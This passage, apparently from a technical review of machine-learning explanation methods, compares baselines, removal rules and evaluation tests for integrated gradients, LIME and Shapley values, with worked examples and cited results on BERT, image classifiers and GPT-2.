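Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found that the mask token was one of the best choices, but they tested it for removing tokens, not as a baseline for integrated gradients. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell, assuming that more unusual inputs cause a larger fall. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on two tasks, judging film reviews and deciding whether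 one sentence follows from another.

The two best rules were replacing tokens with the mask token and changing the attention mask so that other tokens can't attend to the removed one, which keeps every position in place. The better of these two beat the third-best rule by 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and task. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token, and deleting tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than changing the attention mask.

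The two studies' findings are compatible. Hase and colleagues mixed mask tokens with real words, as in the text used throughout BERT and RoBERTa's original training. The integrated gradients path instead starts from text made almost entirely of mask tokens and passes through embeddings between a mask and a word. So the best replacement for removed words is not always the best baseline for integrated gradients.

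Methods are also harder to compare when their usual baselines differ. *Noiser* (2025), which compares attribution methods for language models, describes integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline and Gradient SHAP with a distribution of baselines. If one of them scores better in such a comparison, the baseline may be the reason.

### Averaging over background data

Instead of choosing one baseline, a user can take many real inputs as background data and average the attributions. For integrated gradients, this average is called expected gradients, and Captum's version is Gradient SHAP. It doesn't require a full integral for every baseline:

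1. Draw a baseline $x'$ at random from the background data.
2. Draw a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the gradient at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ and multiply it by $x - x'$, feature by feature.
4. Repeat $k$ times and average the products.

$$\mathrm{EG}_i \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(x_i - x'^{(j)}_i\big)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'^{(j)} + \alpha_j(x - x'^{(j)})\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

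The attributions should add up to the score at the input minus the average score over the background data. With the three baselines from the table above as background data, expected gradients give (0.32, 0.18) in the running example. These add up to 0.5, which is the input's score of 1 minus the average background score of 0.5. Shapley values averaged over the same three baselines are (0.25, 0.25).

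Averaging the baselines before computing attributions gives a different result. The mean of the three baselines is (0.5, 0.33), which the model already scores at 0.83, so integrated gradients from that point give only (0.12, 0.05).

Averaging over background data makes an attribution method less likely to overlook pixels of a particular colour, since most background images aren't black where the whale is. But it can still miss features. In a linear model, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the background mean. If a patient's blood pressure equals that mean, it gets zero attribution because the positive and negative comparisons cancel.

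The background data also determine what the attribution explains. Comparing a rejected loan applicant with all applicants shows why the score is below average. The applicant probably wants to know why it is lower than the scores of approved applicants, which requires using only approved applicants as the background.

Random sampling makes expected gradients converge more slowly than integrated gradients with a single baseline. To explain a language model's uncertainty, *XU-RS* uses 256 background prompts and 512 samples for the small model SmolLM3. For a Llama model, it averages three runs, each with 1,024 prompts and 1,024 samples. Captum draws only five samples by default. Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT did worst in tests by Aghababaei and colleagues. Gradient SHAP took a tenth of the time of integrated gradients with 300 steps, so too few samples may partly explain its poor result.

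### Marginal and conditional removal

Shapley value methods can fill in removed features from background data in two ways. Marginal removal draws the missing values without regard to the remaining features, while conditional removal draws them only from cases that match those features.

Suppose that the data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, and that the model returns $x_1$. For the input (1, 1), the average scores are:

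| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ only when $x_1$ is removed and $x_2$ remains. Marginal removal draws $x_1$ as 0 or 1 with equal chance. Conditional removal sets $x_1$ to 1, because $x_1$ is always 1 when $x_2$ is 1. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0) with marginal removal and (0.25, 0.25) with conditional removal.

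Marginal removal has the advantage of being true to the model. The formula never uses $x_2$, so a developer looking for the columns the model uses would want $x_2$ to get zero attribution. The drawback is that marginal removal runs the model on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur.

Conditional removal is true to the data. Someone who knows only that $x_2$ is 1 can predict the output with certainty, so $x_2$ carries the same information as $x_1$. Covert and colleagues argue that removing a feature should mean not knowing its value, and they show that only conditional removal is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

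A second model, which returns $x_2$, gives the same output as the first on every real input. Conditional removal again gives (0.25, 0.25), but marginal removal now gives (0, 0.5). If $x_1$ is a protected characteristic such as sex and $x_2$ is a close proxy for it, marginal removal shows which of the two columns the model uses, while conditional removal shows that the decision follows the protected characteristic whichever column is used.

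This difference also matters when someone modifies a model to hide its reliance on sensitive features. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, cite work in which researchers did this to fool LIME and SHAP. Such a model can behave differently on inputs that never occur, and LIME and SHAP query many of those inputs. Lin and colleagues prove that two models with similar predictions on real inputs get similar attributions under conditional removal, but their guarantee for marginal removal or a fixed baseline requires the models to agree on all inputs, including impossible ones.

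Conditional removal can be less stable than marginal removal when the input changes. Lin and colleagues show that if the score changes by at most 1 per unit of input, the same limit holds after marginal removal. After conditional removal, their limit also depends on how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the remaining ones. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9 and predictions between −1 and 1, that limit is about 4. Strong correlations therefore weaken this worst-case guarantee, and they are also where the choice of rule matters most.

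Marginal removal needs only a sample of background data, and KernelSHAP uses it by default. Marginal removal copies the missing values together from one background row, which preserves the relationships among them but breaks their relationships with the remaining features. Conditional removal needs the distribution of the missing features for every set of remaining ones, which is over a million distributions for 20 features. A common shortcut is to train a second model to predict the first model's output from only the remaining features. Any error in the second model affects the attributions.

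At a split on a removed feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. Covert and colleagues describe this as a rough approximation of conditional removal, and the error can be large. For example, a tree that returns $x_1$ has one split, on $x_1$. With $x_1$ removed, TreeSHAP averages the two leaves to 0.5 regardless of $x_2$, which gives the marginal answer of (0.5, 0).

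### Interpolated and masked inputs

Interpolation and masking can both produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. In the two-point dataset, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), while masking produces (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The model determines which of these does more harm. The three models below all return 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so they agree on every real input. The attributions are for the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0).

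| Model | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $x_1 + 5\,\max(0,\,x_1 - x_2)^2$ | (1, 0) | (3.5, −2.5) |
| $x_1 + 12\,x_1(1 - x_1)(x_1 - x_2)$ | (3, −2) | (1, 0) |

The second model behaves oddly when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, which affects only the masked inputs, and the third behaves oddly around intermediate values, which affects only the gradients along the path. The attributions still add up to 1 in both cases, so the completeness check can't detect the problem. Comparing the two methods would show that there is a problem, but not which method to trust. Conditional Shapley values with both data points as background are (0.25, 0.25) for all three models, because they depend only on real inputs.

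Real image classifiers show the same kind of odd behaviour on masked inputs. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs with 500 samples each, greying out random superpixels. The grey patches created a pattern of their own, and for about 20% of the altered photographs the classifier's top answer was one of just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze, or a mushroom called hen-of-the-woods. In one photograph of a freight car, greying out part of the car lowered the probability of the freight car class from 0.83 to 0.39, while greying out much of the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003.

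For language models, the closest parallel on the interpolation side is the erratic gradients that Liu and colleagues found near the zero embedding.

### Filling gaps with a generative model

A generative model can replace a removed feature with something plausible. Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainter, a network that fills a hole in a photograph to match its surroundings. They first removed the bird from each of 1,000 bird photographs in four ways and checked how often a classifier still recognised it:

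| What fills the bird's outline | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The bird (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Noise removed the bird even more thoroughly than inpainting, but left a conspicuous bird-shaped patch. The inpainted photographs looked natural.

They then built the inpainter into occlusion and LIME. When a grey patch covered only background, the classifier's probability changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch. Inpainting also slightly reduced localization error, from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME and from 41.9% to 39.0% for occlusion. It made LIME's explanations vary less between random seeds, except for birds and medium-sized objects, where the grey version was more stable. These gains are small, and inpainting takes 0.2 seconds per image, which adds more than three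 minutes to an explanation that uses 1,000 samples.

Inpainting also changes what the attribution measures, because it approximates conditional removal. When a patch covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car, and in such cases the probability often falls less. A part that can be predicted from the rest of the car then gets little credit. A better generator strengthens this effect because it restores such parts more accurately.

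When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and had their inpainter generate a new background, it wrongly added feathers and beaks to the scenery. LIME and Shapley methods often remove most of an image, so users should check how an inpainter fills some heavily masked images before relying on it.

For text, Hase and colleagues tested infilling, in which BERT or RoBERTa proposes replacement words, and averaged the predictions over ten versions. The classifier's accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best of their other rules. This is a reason to be cautious with infilled text, but it doesn't prove that infilling is worse. According to the paper's supplement, they took a majority vote over ten random masks per text for the other rules, but used only one mask for infilling because it was over ten times slower. A fluent replacement can also change the meaning. If "good"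 becomes "bad", the classifier should change its answer, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that the input was strange.

### Training the model on masked inputs

The most direct solution is to train the model on inputs with missing features. Hase and colleagues explain why with the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. The mask token never appeared in training, so the model's score for it depends on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. If occlusion replaces words with the mask token, that arbitrary score affects every word's attribution.

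Their remedy is to add a masked copy of every training example, with the same label and only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. This improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal rules. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The largest loss was 1.5 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, left half of each training batch intact and masked the other half at random rates from 0% to 100%. They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on unmasked text. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and on two artificial reasoning tasks some runs of the larger model failed to converge.

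In Madsen and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary models did worse on fully masked text than a rule that always guesses the most common class. The models with masked fine-tuning matched that rule, which is the best one can expect when only the length of the text remains. In a statistical test on the hidden activations, partly masked texts consistently resembled the training data only after masked fine-tuning. RoBERTa's original training included mask tokens, but fine-tuning on complete text can undo what it learned about them. This may also explain why the mask token did badly as a baseline for Aghababaei and colleagues.

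Madsen and colleagues could not measure how much this improved the attributions, because their quality test itself masks words and so isn't valid for an ordinary model.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies masking from the start of training. Its model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens were masked. On benchmarks, it came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B also has other constraints meant to make it interpretable, so this result doesn't show how much masking alone affects performance.

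A model trained on masked inputs also learns to predict the label from the features that remain. In the two-point dataset, if the correct label equals $x_1$, the model learns that $x_2 = 1$ alone implies a label of 1. Its Shapley values are then (0.25, 0.25), the same as with conditional removal, and the user doesn't have to estimate any distribution separately. This kind of model is unsuitable for someone who wants the marginal answer.

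Most users of hosted chat models can't retrain them. Madsen and colleagues suggest telling such a model in the prompt that the text may contain redactions and replacing each removed passage with "REDACTED". A user can test this placeholder by redacting the whole text. If the model comments on the redactions instead of giving a generic answer, the placeholder is itself acting as a feature.

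## How to test an attribution and compare the two families

When a gradient method and a perturbation method disagree about a prediction, one of them may be wrong, or they may have measured different things. It helps to know when they should agree. Proofs show that in two cases a method from each family gives the same answer, at least with enough samples.

### Smoothed gradients and continuous LIME

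SmoothGrad is a version of saliency that averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added. This helps because a network's gradient can change sharply between almost identical inputs.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared SmoothGrad with a form of LIME for continuous features, which they call C-LIME. C-LIME also draws noisy copies of the input instead of masking features. It then fits a linear model to the scores, with equal weights and no penalty term. If both methods use the same noise, their expected attributions are identical:

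$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(a)\big] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big)$$

Here $a$ is a noisy copy of the input and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If every feature gets independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the attribution of feature $i$ is $\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))/\sigma^2$.

For C-LIME, the proof uses the fact that the slope of a least-squares line is the covariance divided by the variance. For SmoothGrad, it uses Stein's lemma, by which this ratio equals the average gradient under Gaussian noise.

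In the running example, $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with input (2, 1), the slope is 1 when the noisy sum falls below 1 and 0 otherwise. The expected attribution of both features is therefore the probability that noise pushes the sum from 3 to below 1. (Some noisy copies have negative inputs, and the calculation applies the formula to them too.)

| Noise $\sigma$ | Attribution of each feature |
|---|---|
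| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.24 |

Plain saliency gives (0, 0) here. Smoothing recovers some of the signal, but it still gives average slopes, which don't sum to the change in the score or reflect that $x_1$ is twice as large as $x_2$.

The right-hand side of the theorem contains only inputs and scores. Someone with query access can therefore estimate a smoothed gradient without running a backward pass:

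1. Put the features on a common scale, so that the same noise is reasonable for all of them.
2. Draw noisy copies of the input and record the model's score for each.
3. Fit a linear model to the scores. Its coefficients estimate the smoothed gradient.

Estimating an attribution from scores alone takes more samples, because a gradient contains a slope for every feature, while a score is a single number that reflects all features at once. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed accuracy, a number of samples proportional to $\log d$ is enough for SmoothGrad with $d$ features, while their bound for C-LIME grows with $d \log d$. With a 5% chance of failure, going from 10 to 1,000 features roughly doubles the bound for SmoothGrad and multiplies the bound for C-LIME by almost 190.

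These are worst-case guarantees, and Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer samples in practice. They trained small networks on simulated data with 2 features, online shopping data with 11 and bankruptcy data with 15. The two methods' attributions nearly coincided after about 100 samples. SmoothGrad converged faster, and both methods converged faster with less noise. Images have far more features than these datasets, so the difference in the bounds could matter much more for them.

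More noise also makes the expected attributions less sensitive to small changes in the input. If the gradient's length never exceeds 4 and $\sigma$ is 1, moving the input by 0.1 changes the attribution by at most 0.2.

The theorem requires continuous inputs, so it doesn't cover ordinary LIME with its masks. It does apply to versions of LIME that add the same Gaussian noise, including some that Tan and colleagues proposed. Agarwal and colleagues state it for any function, but Stein's lemma fails for functions with jumps, such as the tree that returns 0.8 for incomes above 50,000 dollars and 0.3 otherwise. For an applicant at exactly 50,000 dollars and noise of 10,000 dollars, SmoothGrad gives zero. C-LIME, which uses only the model's outputs, is more informative here because it gives about 0.02 per thousand dollars.

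### Image LIME and integrated gradients

The second link concerns LIME as people actually run it on images, with patches that are either kept or replaced. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out what its coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. For a linear model with slope $\lambda_u$ at pixel $u$, the coefficient of a patch is

$$\phi_{\text{patch}} = \sum_{u \in \text{patch}} \lambda_u\,(x_u - x'_u)$$

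where $x'$ is the replacement image. Integrated gradients with $x'$ as the baseline give each pixel $\lambda_u (x_u - x'_u)$, so adding them up over the patch gives the same number. The kernel width has no effect on it. Apart from sampling error and LIME's small penalty term, the agreement is exact.

For nonlinear models it is only approximate. Garreau and Mardaoui ran both methods on 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 larger ones from ImageNet. They compared the sets of patches that each method gave the highest positive attributions, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

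| Network | Layers | Top 5 patches | Top 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simplest network | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, largest | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

A similarity of 0.43 corresponds to three shared patches out of five, and choosing patches at random would give about 0.05. The methods clearly agree more than chance would predict, even on large networks, but the near-perfect match came from a network that classifies only 35% of images correctly. Some of the disagreement may also come from numerical error, since Garreau and Mardaoui used 1,000 samples for LIME and 20 steps for integrated gradients. Even where the top patches matched, their attribution values were quite different.

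The link disappears for models that aren't smooth. For a random forest, integrated gradients are zero everywhere, while LIME still produces coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one patch, LIME gives that patch a coefficient of 1. If it extends over $p$ patches and the kernel is wide, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$. With ten patches, each coefficient is about 0.002, so the shape nearly disappears from the explanation even though all ten patches are necessary. The Shapley value would give each patch a tenth.

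On a modern network, a mismatch between LIME and integrated gradients is normal and doesn't prove that either has a bug. It makes sense to check one's code for bugs on a linear model first, because both methods should reproduce the formula above there.

### Repeat the run and change the baseline

The test that takes the least computation is to rerun a sampling method with new random seeds. If the top features change, the user needs more samples or, for LIME, perhaps a wider kernel. Saliency, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline involve no random draws, so they pass this test automatically.

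A high score for stability and sparseness is weak evidence that an attribution is right, because a method that returned the same short list of features for every patient would do very well on both. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, train a network to merge six attribution methods for a language model that classifies Alzheimer's disease, and score the result on these two measures.

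One can also retrain the model with a new seed and explain the same prediction again. If a table lists height in centimetres in one column and in inches in another, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first column, and the next a model that relies on the second. Attributions that correctly describe each model must then rank the two columns in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such strong correlation no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (ordering every pair of features). The proof is machine-checked in Lean. The simplest solution is to report the two columns as a group, without ranking one above the other.

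For methods with a baseline, the next step is to try several plausible baselines and note which conclusions hold for all of them. In the running example, integrated gradients attribute 67% of the change in the score to $x_1$ with the baseline (0, 0), and 60% with (0.5, 0). With any non-negative baseline that scores below 1, $x_1$ gets more credit than $x_2$ because it changes by more. A user could safely report that $x_1$ contributed more, but should state the baseline alongside any percentage.

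### Randomise the model's weights

An attribution is supposed to describe what the network has learned, so it should change if one destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

1. Compute the attribution with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute it again.
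3. Continue downward, one layer or block at a time, until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new attribution with the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied the weight-randomization test to Inception v3, an image classifier, and to smaller networks for digits and clothing. Plain gradients passed because they changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that discards negative signals at every ReLU, barely changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

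The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. The rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were kept, but stayed high when they were ignored. The bird in the photograph was still visible in the unsigned map after several blocks had been randomised. With a black baseline, black pixels always get zero attribution, so a white digit on a black background stands out even if the gradients are pure noise. Gradient times input has the same problem.

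In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them, with over 95% training accuracy. The signs of the integrated gradients attributions changed, but the digit's outline remained. An analyst judging the map by eye might have taken it for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits. Both tests therefore require a numerical comparison that keeps the signs.

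Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or Shapley values, although the procedure works for any method. LIME and Shapley values depend on the weights only through the scores, so their attributions will almost certainly change when the scores do. For them, the test mainly catches software errors, such as explaining the wrong model or the wrong class.

A failure is also hard to interpret, because the outcome may depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that it does. In a photograph with one prominent object, there may be little else for a map to highlight, whether or not the network is trained. The paper therefore uses pictures that contain several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Guided backpropagation, which failed the original test, passes this one: it highlights the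 right object for each network, and its maps differ from those of a random network. I would still not use it to debug a model on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely depend on the weights.

### Delete the top-ranked features

A deletion test removes the highest-ranked features first, and a steep early fall in the model's score counts as a good result. Many studies plot the scores and report the area under the curve. Some repeat the test with the lowest-ranked features first, in which case the score should stay high for as long as possible.

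The test can fail to distinguish between attributions when features can replace each other. In the running example, removing either feature alone leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. The attributions (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) therefore get the same result.

A more serious objection is that the test uses the same operation as perturbation methods. Its first step measures what occlusion computes, and Shapley values are averages of similar measurements. If the test and the method also share a removal rule, a good result partly confirms only that the method's values were calculated correctly.

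Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) show in *The Directed Prediction Change* that the bias is broader than this and favours any method that compares the input with a baseline, including integrated gradients and a version of DeepLIFT. They prove that for linear models these two get the best possible result in a deletion test. The plain gradient did barely better than random numbers, even though it describes a linear model's behaviour perfectly.

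In the investment model from the first section, the gradient ranks the second investment highest. But removing that investment lowers the prediction by only 10,000 dollars, while removing the first lowers it by 105,000. The gradient therefore scores poorly on the deletion test, even though its ranking by sensitivity is correct.

To test such methods fairly, Iselborn and colleagues also consider whether the test raises or lowers each feature. A positive gradient means that raising a feature should raise the score. If the score falls when the test lowers that feature, the gradient is confirmed, but if it falls when the test raises the feature, the gradient is contradicted. They applied both the ordinary and the directed test to 4,744 explanations of credit decisions and skin-lesion images. In the ordinary test, integrated gradients consistently did worse when the final multiplication by the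 difference from the baseline was left out, leaving only an average slope. These slopes did better in the directed test, though the effect was weaker on images. Iselborn and colleagues recommend using the two tests together, each for the kind of method it suits.

Deletion tests, like perturbation-based attribution methods, run the model on inputs with missing parts. The model may behave differently on these artificial inputs than on real ones, so both the attributions and the tests may mislead.

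### Retraining and planted answers

One way to address the problem of unusual inputs is to retrain the model after each deletion. The best-known version is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Sarpong and Commey include among the standard evaluation methods. ROAR removes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. The new model was trained on inputs with gaps, so a drop in accuracy reflects lost information.

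Retraining after removing a feature tests a different model from the one that needed explaining. If two columns always agree and the original model uses only the first, removing that column doesn't reduce performance, because the new model learns to use the second, and so a correct attribution looks wrong. Retraining does show which features carry information that the rest of the data lacks, which is useful for choosing what data to collect. The masked fine-tuning by Madsen and colleagues avoids part of the problem, because the user explains and tests the same model.

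Another response is to build data in which a planted feature determines the label, train a model on it, and check whether the attribution finds that feature. Shrikumar and colleagues did this with artificial DNA sequences, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did it with pictures containing several objects. The network may solve the task in some other way, so before blaming the attribution method, one should change the planted feature and confirm that the model's score responds. A method that succeeds on planted data may still fail on real data, where the relevant patterns are usually less tidy.

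### How often methods agree

Ancona and colleagues suggested an early measure for comparing methods, called Sensitivity-N. An attribution satisfies it if, for every group of $N$ features, the attributions in the group add up to the change in the score when one removes the whole group:

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S) \qquad \text{for all } S \text{ with } |S| = N$$

Occlusion satisfies this for $N = 1$ by definition, and every complete method satisfies it when $N$ is the total number of features. No method can satisfy it for all values of $N$ unless the features' effects on the masked inputs add up. In the running example, integrated gradients match the removal of both features (both sides equal 1) but not the removal of $x_1$ alone (2/3 versus 0). In practice, evaluators therefore draw random groups of features and measure how well the two sides correlate. A method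 can do well for small groups and badly for large ones, so the best method may depend on the group size.

Later, Krishna and colleagues measured how much six methods disagreed on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. Saliency and Shapley values measure different things and should often differ, so some disagreement is expected. The correlation doesn't separate these differences from errors.

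When a study prefers one method, the reader needs to know how it compared them. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* compares integrated gradients with Kernel SHAP on DistilBERT, a small language model, using sentences from film reviews. It finds integrated gradients more stable and closer to human intuition. It bases this on inspecting examples and reports no scores, so it is weak evidence about which method describes the model better. An intuitive explanation can also be wrong, because a model may use words that no human would consider relevant, as the newsgroup classifier did with "Posting".

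### Checks against measured effects inside language models

Recent work on language models often attributes the output to hidden features or components instead of input words. Researchers can test these attributions more directly by changing a component inside the model and observing how the output changes.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, a small, old language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates hidden activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. They trained a small neural classifier on 116 of these features to predict whether a film-review sentence was positive, and used three methods to compute attributions for it. Then they raised each feature inside GPT-2 and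 measured how this shifted the model's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

| Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the first two correlations with size were statistically significant. The three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that the methods have found what drives the model's output.

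That warning is sound, but the low correlations don't show that the attributions were wrong. The attributions explain the small classifier, while the measured effects concern GPT-2's own next word. If the two models use different features, even a perfect explanation of the classifier would correlate poorly with those effects. The study also doesn't compare the two families, despite the name SHAP, because the SHAP library's DeepExplainer, which it used for the neural classifier, works backward through the network as DeepLIFT does. Three closely related methods can easily agree and share the same errors.

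Xie and Al-Moubayed also planted known changes in 100 pairs of sentences. In one set they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and in the other they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They checked whether the features whose activation had changed received high attributions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that switching a feature off may leave it near its background average, and any feature close to its baseline gets an attribution close to zero. In either case, an attribution is unlikely to show what is missing from a text.

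Arora and colleagues compared more methods on a benchmark for finding the components of a language model that matter for a task. The test keeps the top-ranked components and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a different prompt. With a good ranking, the model still prefers the right answer when few components are kept. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, learns the ranking by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random number of components to keep, softly replaces the others, and adjusts the scores to preserve the output.

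Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on average on the benchmark's public leaderboard, and the runner-up scored 1.95. Random rankings get about 0.25, and scores can go far above 1 because removing components that work against the right answer may strengthen the model's preference for that answer beyond the full model's. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide poor results for small sets of components. On a second measure, which rewards preserving the right answer with few components, integrated gradients came close to Matryoshka attribution and beat it in some settings. Matryoshka attribution also trains on almost the same operation that the benchmark uses for scoring. This helps if the goal is to find components that matter under that operation, but the score is not independent proof that the ranking is right in other respects.

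Replacing components one at a time is a perturbation method, while expected gradients and AttnLRP use backward passes. All three produced rankings similar to Matryoshka attribution's. The weaker gradient methods differed from it mainly on the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and much less on the attention heads. The rankings therefore differed between strong and weak methods, and the strong ones came from both families. Arora and colleagues also prove that after one step of ordinary gradient descent, their scores equal a form of integrated gradients in expectation, apart from a constant shift. Further training moves the scores away from it.

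These results are for components and are averaged over many prompts for a task. They don't show which method is best for scoring the words of a single prompt. In that setting, Liu and colleagues found integrated gradients ahead of all other methods on one model and well behind on another.

### What an impossibility theorem proves

You can't answer some common questions from an attribution, even one that passes every test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

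One feature is enough to see the problem. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness then forces the attribution to be the score at 1 minus the score at 0. All three of these models get the same attribution:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(3x, 2 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

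A small increase in the feature raises the first score, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The attribution does not indicate which of these will happen.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user wants to distinguish two ways in which the model might behave near the input, such as rising or falling with income, and decides by looking at the attribution. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed chances of deciding correctly in the two cases, whichever model of each kind the user faces. Then, for any decision rule,

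$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof works like the table, by fixing the model's behaviour near the input and changing the function farther away until the attribution takes any desired value.

The result has two main conditions. The baseline, or at least some of the background data, must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include the bent functions, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size. The result doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear.

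A positive attribution doesn't mean that raising the feature will raise the score, so it doesn't settle questions of recourse, such as whether an applicant should raise or lower the feature to get a loan. A zero attribution doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature, which matters when checking whether a model responds to something it should ignore, like a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival, a conclusion the values alone don't justify.

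A worst-case theorem might matter little for the networks people train, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, picked 20 test examples, and moved single features by up to 10% of their range to find the true answers. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

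The theorem describes what follows when a method satisfies both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients do. It doesn't show that integrated gradients or Shapley values divide the change from the baseline incorrectly. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

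Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing a feature and running the model again to find out how that change would affect the output. To advise a loan applicant, one could score the application at 20 incomes around the actual one, which takes 20 forward passes and only query access. The user has to decide beforehand which features may change, how far, and how large a change in the score would matter.
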